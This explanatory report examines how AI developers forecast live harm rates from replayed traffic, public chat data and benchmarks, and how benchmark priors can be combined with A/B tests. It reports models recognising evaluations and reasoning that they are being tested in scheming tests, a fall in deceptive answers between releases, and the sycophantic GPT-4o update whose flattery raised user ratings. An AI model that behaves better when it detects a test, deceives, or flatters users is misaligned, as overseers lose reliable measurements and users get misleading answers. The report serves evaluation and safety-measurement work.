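A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does with real users. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by asking separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work as real use or evaluation. The copies classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions.

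A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, so Williams and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested for alignment in 26.8% of runs on a set of scheming tests, which check whether a model deceives or sabotages in pursuit of a goal, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. A monitor also judged that this awareness influenced decisions more often in those tests than in replay.

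These figures do not explain the failures of the Challenging Prompts benchmark, because it consists of real conversations, while this experiment used scheming tests, coding problems, mathematics competitions and similar sets. OpenAI says many of its own evaluations come from production traffic and do not share the problem. Test recognition is a reason to distrust scores on invented prompts, which most public safety benchmarks use, and it probably matters more for deception than for a request to write a racist joke.

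Replay may be losing some of its advantage. For the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model showed such awareness. Stated awareness does not seem to account for the improvement, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Coding tasks that need simulated tools are also harder to reproduce realistically than chats.

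### Differences between replay and the live product

Most of replay's largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came from the replay system rather than the use of old prompts. Williams and colleagues isolated this cause by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. Because the prompts matched exactly, any remaining gap from the live rate had to come from the replay system or sampling noise. The team suspects the main cause was replay software that differed from the live product's, and has since replaced that software.

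OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports later figures that support this. A replay of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic had a median error of 1.2, and most errors were no larger than sampling noise would produce. This tests only the replay system, because a real forecast also has to use prompts from before the release.

OpenAI had also published replay forecasts for GPT-5.5, but the improvement changed the system so much that OpenAI could not fairly check those forecasts against live rates. A developer that wants to check its forecasts would have to keep the old system running until the live rates are available, or rerun the old forecasts on the new system.

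For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, rather than with the old model's production rate, so an error that affects both replays equally cancels. Two changes were statistically significant at the 10% level: a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and a fall of about 40% in bad responses on mental health. OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories tested, so one of the two changes could easily be due to chance.

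### Harm rates that drift within a release

Harm rates often varied more within a release than between releases, so forecasting from last month's traffic, or comparing a new model with last month's live rate, can mislead by assuming that little else has changed. This finding compares medians that Williams and colleagues calculated from weekly rates. For roughly the quarter of categories that varied most, the change of model mattered more.

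The rate can change because of updates to the system prompt, or because students ask different questions in term time than in the holidays. Some of the variation must also be sampling noise. The 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 cover about seven weeks, so a harm with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week, and its weekly rate would vary widely by chance. The finding is therefore more convincing for common misbehaviour than for rare harms.

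A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole change in rate to the new model, whatever the mixture of causes. Suppose the old model's rate was 20 per 100,000 last month, and a change to the system prompt has since raised it to 30. If the new model's rate is 40, comparing it with last month's rate gives an increase of 20, but the new model is responsible for only 10 of that. Running the old model alongside the new one removes this error, provided both arms get the same system prompt changes and safeguards.

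Drift is also a reason to use recent data. Williams and colleagues sampled prompts from the previous model's whole deployment and concluded afterwards that prompts from the latest weeks might have worked better. The same would apply to replays that supply covariates for a live test.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's traffic because it is private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

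Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replay on recent private traffic. They were right about which of two models would have the higher live rate in a category 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but probably not accurate enough for a developer to base a release on.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation with live rates was 0.65 on the pooled data, which again mixes common and rare kinds of misbehaviour. They also ranked the five models within each category, which avoids that problem, and found an average rank correlation of 0.57 between WildChat and live use. WildChat therefore helps show which model is worse, but the size of the rate is much less certain. The range containing 95% of the forecasts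 included errors of up to about 11-fold.

WildChat conversations predicted production rates badly for behaviour that depends on tools or long tasks. In the six categories most tied to such work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so the sample gives a model few chances to misreport a search or unfinished code.

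Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that appear in both rankings, the order almost perfectly matched published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios (rank correlation 0.97). No live rates from the other companies were available, so the agreement is between two offline measures. Sheahan and Carroll note that both measures could reflect general model quality.

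### Other releases with offline and live results

OpenAI has published a few other comparisons, some involving an actual A/B test. The best match is for sycophancy in GPT-5. OpenAI reports that the offline score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, close to the falls of 69% and 75% in its early A/B tests. The offline evaluation used messages resembling production traffic and the change was large, both of which made agreement more likely. The match is also reassuring because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn to score well without improving for users.

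Deception fell between OpenAI o3 and GPT-5 Thinking both in tests designed to provoke it and in conversations representative of ordinary use, but it fell more in the tests. The share of deceptive answers fell by factors of about 3 to 10 on three such tests, including a fall from 87% to 9% on one that asked about images OpenAI had removed. In the representative conversations, a monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of those from a near-final GPT-5 Thinking, a factor of 2.3. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks with broken tools and missing information, much like those in the tests, so the larger improvement on the tests is not surprising.

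Benchmark and online results on self-harm disagreed for GPT-5.3 Instant, and again two months later for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the benchmark share of unsafe answers to self-harm prompts was 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant, 11.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 12.2% for GPT-5.5 Instant. The share nearly doubled over two releases, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm in its online experiments at either release.

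The benchmark score may have changed because of unusual prompts that rarely occur in live use, or both live tests may have been too small to detect a change. OpenAI again does not report the number of graded turns, so the published information is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

In all of these comparisons, someone graded live replies for the harm in question, which nobody did for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy either, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the offline scores looked good, and OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

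The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test had plenty of data for what it measured, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings, which it believes helped make the model more sycophantic, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Because flattery could raise the ratings, the test may have counted the harm as a benefit.

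CUPED or any other control variate would have narrowed the confidence interval around that favourable result, giving OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the new version. It would not have shown whether the model was encouraging them to act on impulse or stay angry.

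## Benchmark scores as substitutes or priors for live data

A benchmark score is evidence about how harmful a new model will be, even though it cannot remove noise from an A/B test. A developer could use the score as a surrogate for live harm labels and skip live grading, but this relies on assumptions that nobody can check for a new model without live data. The developer could instead use the score as a prior and average its prediction with the live result. This often makes the estimate more accurate when live data are scarce, but it does so by pulling the estimate towards the benchmark's prediction, which can hide a real increase in harm.

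### Conditions for replacing the live outcome

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate in place of the outcome they care about. A trial might measure cholesterol, for example, because heart attacks take years to appear. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) applies the theory of surrogates to online experiments. It gives two conditions for using a language model's predictions of people's behaviour in place of the behaviour itself.

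The first condition, surrogacy, requires the score to capture everything about the change that affects the outcome. If *Y* is the outcome, *S* the score, *X* the covariates and *W* the arm, then

$$Y \perp W \mid X, S$$

A benchmark score can substitute for live data only if knowing the arm doesn't help an analyst predict the outcome once they know the score and the covariates. For a safety benchmark, this means two models with the same score must have the same live harm rate.

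The second condition, comparability, requires the relation between score and outcome to be the same in the new test as in past tests. The analyst can then use past tests to fit a calibration function μ, which gives the average outcome for each score, and estimate the effect as

$$\hat\Delta = E[\mu(X,S) \mid \text{arm B}] - E[\mu(X,S) \mid \text{arm A}]$$

The score can be on a different scale from the outcome, because μ converts one to the other.

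The first condition fails for extremism, because four OpenAI models had the same perfect published safety score but very different live rates. The second condition fails if a developer trains a model to do well on the benchmark, since the score can then improve without any change in live harm.

Random noise in the score causes a further error. If the calibration is a straight line, Persson and colleagues show that noise shrinks the estimated effect by the factor

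$$R = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

Suppose successive models' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and each measured score comes from 100 prompts. At an unsafe rate of 5%, the noise in each measured score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so *R* is 0.65 and the estimated effect is about a third too small. Using more prompts would reduce this error.

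### The Upworthy headlines

Persson and colleagues tried the method on data from Upworthy, a US media site that tested rival headlines on its visitors between 2013 and 2015. They used 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. For each headline, they asked GPT-4o mini ten times what share of typical readers would click and averaged the answers, so each headline had one score, as each model does on a benchmark.

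Among real readers, phrasing the headline as a question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points.

| Source of the estimate | Effect, percentage points | Share of the real effect | Gap from the real effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% | – |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
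| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

Every method got the direction of the effect right. Persson and colleagues conclude that the last two, which can fit curved relations, reduce the gap to within sampling error. This is fairly weak support for those methods, because both estimates still miss about a third of the effect, and a larger dataset might have shown that the shortfall was not due to chance.

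They also fitted each calibration to the earliest 80% of the tests and used it to predict click rates in the rest. Linear calibration missed the average click rate by 3.8 standard errors, while the two flexible methods missed it by 1.6 and 1.4. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary for a general audience, presents the 3.8 as a test of the calibrated effects. In the paper, 3.8 is the error in the average click rate, and the error in the effect is the 2.3 in the table.

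Spotify calls the Upworthy data a near-ideal case because the outcome is a simple click and the headlines are similar pieces of text. A new chat model can differ from the old one in far more ways, and its developer has only a handful of past releases to learn from. Even with the Upworthy data, Persson and colleagues calculated a worst-case error of 3.3 for a shift between early and late tests. A difference in click rates cannot exceed 1, so the calculation could not have ruled out a large error, although the actual error was tiny.

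Past tests can show that a calibration is wrong, but not that it will hold for a new kind of change. Spotify therefore says these experiments are valid "only by assumption, not by design", and adds that the assumption is weakest for the novel changes where skipping a live test would save the most.

### Evaluations before experiments

Spotify recommends using offline evaluations to decide what to test. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024) treats them mainly as necessary criteria. A candidate must pass them to reach an A/B test, but it still needs that test because offline results will seldom be rich and trustworthy enough to replace it.

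Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* supports this with the company's own data. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent regressions in secondary metrics, such as shorter sessions or more crashes, and no offline evaluation had flagged these.

The 42% shows how often a live test catches harm in a dimension that nobody evaluated offline, but it is weaker evidence of whether a hate-speech benchmark predicts live hate speech. It is also not the failure rate of offline evaluations. According to Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, many experiments test system updates or new infrastructure that nobody expects to improve the user's experience, so an evaluation of output quality would have little to measure.

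### Averaging the benchmark's prediction with the live result

A developer that runs the live test anyway can combine its results with the benchmark scores. Statistical agencies do something similar in small-area estimation. If a survey reaches only 15 households in a district, the agency uses a method called shrinkage to pull that district's estimate towards the value predicted by a regression on census or tax records.

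Let *L* be the live estimate of the difference between the arms, with variance *V*. Let *M* be the change that the benchmark predicts, and σ² the variance of that prediction's error. A weighted average of the two is

$$\hat\Delta_w = wL + (1-w)M$$

If the two errors are independent and average zero, the mean squared error is *w*²*V* + (1 − *w*)²σ². Setting its derivative to zero gives *wV* = (1 − *w*)σ², and so

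$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{V+\sigma^2}, \qquad \hat\Delta_w = \frac{L/V + M/\sigma^2}{1/V + 1/\sigma^2}$$

The second form is a precision-weighted average, where precision is one divided by variance. Bayes' rule gives the same answer when both errors are normally distributed.

In the running example, 10,000 graded turns per arm give *V* = 600, in squared units of harmful turns per 100,000. Suppose this time that both models get the same benchmark score, so the benchmark predicts no change, and that its errors have a standard deviation of 10. The live result then gets a weight of 100/700, or one seventh. If the live estimate is 20, which is also the true increase, the combined estimate is only 2.9.

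The prior in this example has as much weight as 60,000 graded turns in each arm, six times the actual data. Before the test, the prior puts the chance of an increase of 20 or more at 2.3%. If the live data then show an increase of exactly 20, that chance rises to only 3.2%.

A prior can also push the estimate up. If the benchmark had predicted an increase of 15, a live estimate of zero would have risen to 12.9, while the same live estimate of 20 would have fallen to 15.7.

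### Trading bias for variance

Shrinkage makes the estimate much less variable but biases it towards the prior. Root mean squared error accounts for both variance and bias. The table varies the true effect while keeping the prior centred on no change and the old model's rate at 20 per 100,000.

| True increase per 100,000 | Average combined estimate | Root mean squared error, live data alone | Root mean squared error, combined |
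|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 22.4 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 24.5 | 17.5 |
| 40 | 5.7 | 28.3 | 34.5 |
| 60 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 51.6 |

When harm doubles from 20 to 40, the combined estimate has an error of 17.5, compared with 24.5 for the live estimate, but on average it reports only a seventh of the increase. A developer that skipped the test and always answered "no change" would have an error of 20, which is also smaller than the live estimate's. Mean squared error can favour a method that almost never detects an increase in harm, so it is a poor guide for a release decision.

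The combined estimate is the less accurate of the two when the true increase exceeds about 31 per 100,000. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call this kind of limit the bias threshold in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*. They explain that no method of combining a single unbiased estimate with a possibly biased one can be more accurate than the unbiased estimate alone at every level of bias.

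If the developer knew the benchmark's bias, it could choose a weight for the benchmark's prediction that always improved the estimate. Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026) prove this for borrowing from past experiments, however large the bias, in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*. But the only direct evidence of the bias is the gap between the prediction and the live estimate. That gap is at least as noisy as the live estimate, so the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the effect.

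Some methods adjust the weight to the size of the gap. One simple rule in Oberst and colleagues' paper adds the squared gap to the estimated variances, which amounts to

$$w = \frac{(L-M)^2}{(L-M)^2+V}$$

when the prediction itself has no sampling noise. A live estimate of 20 would then become 8, and one of 60 would become 51. In their comparison of several such methods, most did worst when the bias was about three to five times the live estimate's standard error, large enough to matter but still hard to detect.

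Shrinkage has a stronger guarantee when a developer estimates many effects together. James and Stein showed in 1961 that, with three or more effects, it can reduce the total squared error. Rosenman and colleagues (2020) build on this work in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* to pull noisy experimental results towards biased observational ones. A developer could do the same across 20 categories of harm. But the guarantee applies only to the total error, which could fall because of smaller errors in 19 stable categories even if the error grew in the one category where harm rose.

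### Borrowing from earlier data in clinical trials

Clinical researchers have studied priors of this kind closely, because they sometimes add patients from earlier trials to a small control group. The equivalent in a chatbot test is to add last month's graded turns from the old model to arm A. The added turns measure the same outcome for the same model, and no benchmark is needed.

Old data are worth less than new data if the rate drifts. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* gives a formula for treatment effects that also works for rates. If an earlier study has standard error σ_H and true values vary between studies with standard deviation τ, the prior's variance is

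$$2\tau^2 + \sigma_H^2$$

The variation counts twice because the old study and the new one each differ from the long-run average. With 700,000 earlier turns at a rate of 20 per 100,000, σ_H² is about 2.9. If the rate drifts with a standard deviation of 5, the prior's variance is about 53, and the 700,000 turns provide only as much information as about 38,000 current ones. They still reduce the standard error of the estimated difference from 24.5 to about 21. Most of the remaining noise comes from the new model, which has no earlier data.

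Clinical statisticians protect themselves against a misleading prior by mixing it with a vague one. In the robust prior that *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes, the weight on the vague part represents the probability that the old and new data conflict. Suppose a developer gives 80% of the weight to the benchmark's prediction of no change, with its standard deviation of 10, and 20% to a prior with a standard deviation of 100. The combined estimates are then:

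| Extra harmful turns in arm B | Live estimate per 100,000 | Benchmark prior alone | Robust prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 60 | 8.6 | 28.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 14.3 | 92.8 |

The robust prior discounts the prediction of no change when the live data clearly conflict with it, as they do with ten extra harmful turns. It helps little when the harmful-output rate doubles, because two extra harmful turns barely conflict with that prediction. The result also depends on the 20% weight, which *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* notes is difficult to choose because it reflects the investigators' confidence in the old data.

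According to *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data*, researchers who borrow outside data to make a significance test more powerful have to give up strict control of false positives. In a safety test, a prior that predicts more harm makes a real increase in harm easier to detect but also produces more false alarms. A prior that predicts no change does the opposite.

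### Too few past releases to set the prior

The standard deviation of 10 in the example is invented. A developer would estimate the real value by comparing the benchmark's past predictions with live results. Williams and colleagues fitted a line to only three past models in each category, which leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the size of the errors. If the errors are normally distributed and their estimated standard deviation is 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 4.5 to 320.

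The developer could pool categories to get more data. Across the 27 release-to-release changes that Williams and colleagues list for content harms, the root mean square change was about 15 per 100,000. All three changes for hate, the harm in the running example, were larger than 20, with a root mean square of 23. A prior with a standard deviation of 23 would shrink a live estimate of 20 to 9.4 instead of 2.9. The figure of 23 is also uncertain, because it comes from three changes that include drift as well as the effect of each model.

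Another option is to use a statistical test to decide whether to borrow, but the result depends on what the test must show. One method that Oberst and colleagues review combines the two sources unless the test detects a difference between them. With 10,000 turns per arm, it would nearly always combine them, even if harm had doubled. Zhang, Ham and Jasin propose borrowing only when the test shows that the bias is small. That rule would almost never allow borrowing here, because the live estimate's 95% margin of error is about 48 per 100,000.

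### Whether a release test should use a prior

The best argument for a prior is its accuracy over many releases. If true changes scatter around the benchmark's predictions with a standard deviation of 10, the combined estimate has a root mean squared error of 9.3 across releases, compared with about 24.5 for live data alone. A developer that reacted to every unadjusted estimate would spend much of its time investigating two or three chance events.

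In simulations on Upworthy's data, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, found that a fine-tuned language model's predictions were a useful starting point, even though the model identified the best headline in only 47% of tests. They treated each prediction as a small imaginary sample, so that a predicted click rate of 1% might count as ten clicks from 1,000 views, and used past tests to choose the sample's size. With little traffic, their method earned 8–9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test followed by a switch to the winner. Predictions alone did about as well at first, but fell behind as live data accumulated.

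Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, adds that conventional trials also rely on prior beliefs, for instance when researchers choose a sample size. A formal prior lets others see and dispute those beliefs. Readers of a release report will probably weigh a good benchmark score against a worrying live result anyway, without saying how much weight they give each.

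But a wrong prior has much worse consequences in a safety test than in a headline test, where the publisher loses some clicks. Developers also use benchmarks to decide which models reach the A/B test, so most models they test live will have passed, and a prior based on the score will usually predict little or no increase in harm. The live test is most useful when that prediction is wrong, but the prior also does the most damage in those cases.

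Ji notes that borrowing is especially useful for rare diseases and for trials in children, where researchers may be unable to recruit enough patients. A chatbot developer with enough live traffic often has a better option, which is to grade more replies to risky prompts. This reduces the standard error without adding bias.

Relying on the benchmark would sometimes be the more cautious choice. GPT-5.3 Instant's self-harm score got worse with no measured increase online, so a prior based on the benchmark would have raised the estimate of live harm. A developer could grade more live outputs after a bad score without using a good score to discount a bad live result. This asymmetry seems reasonable when missing an increase is worse than a delay.

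A developer that uses a prior can follow the practice regulators expect in medicine. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance from the US drug regulator, tells companies to specify and justify the prior in advance and to address its influence on the results. In a safety report, the developer could first give the live estimate, here 20 per 100,000 with a 95% interval from −28 to 68, and then show the combined estimate under several priors. All the priors in this table predict no change.

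| Prior's standard deviation | Graded turns per arm the prior is worth | Combined estimate | Probability that the increase is at least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 240,000 | 0.8 | 0.004% |
| 10 | 60,000 | 2.9 | 3% |
| 23 | 11,000 | 9.4 | 26% |
| 50 | 2,400 | 16.1 | 43% |

The live data are the same in every row. With only 10,000 turns per arm, the estimated probability of a doubling depends largely on the standard deviation the developer chooses, and can range from almost zero to close to one half.
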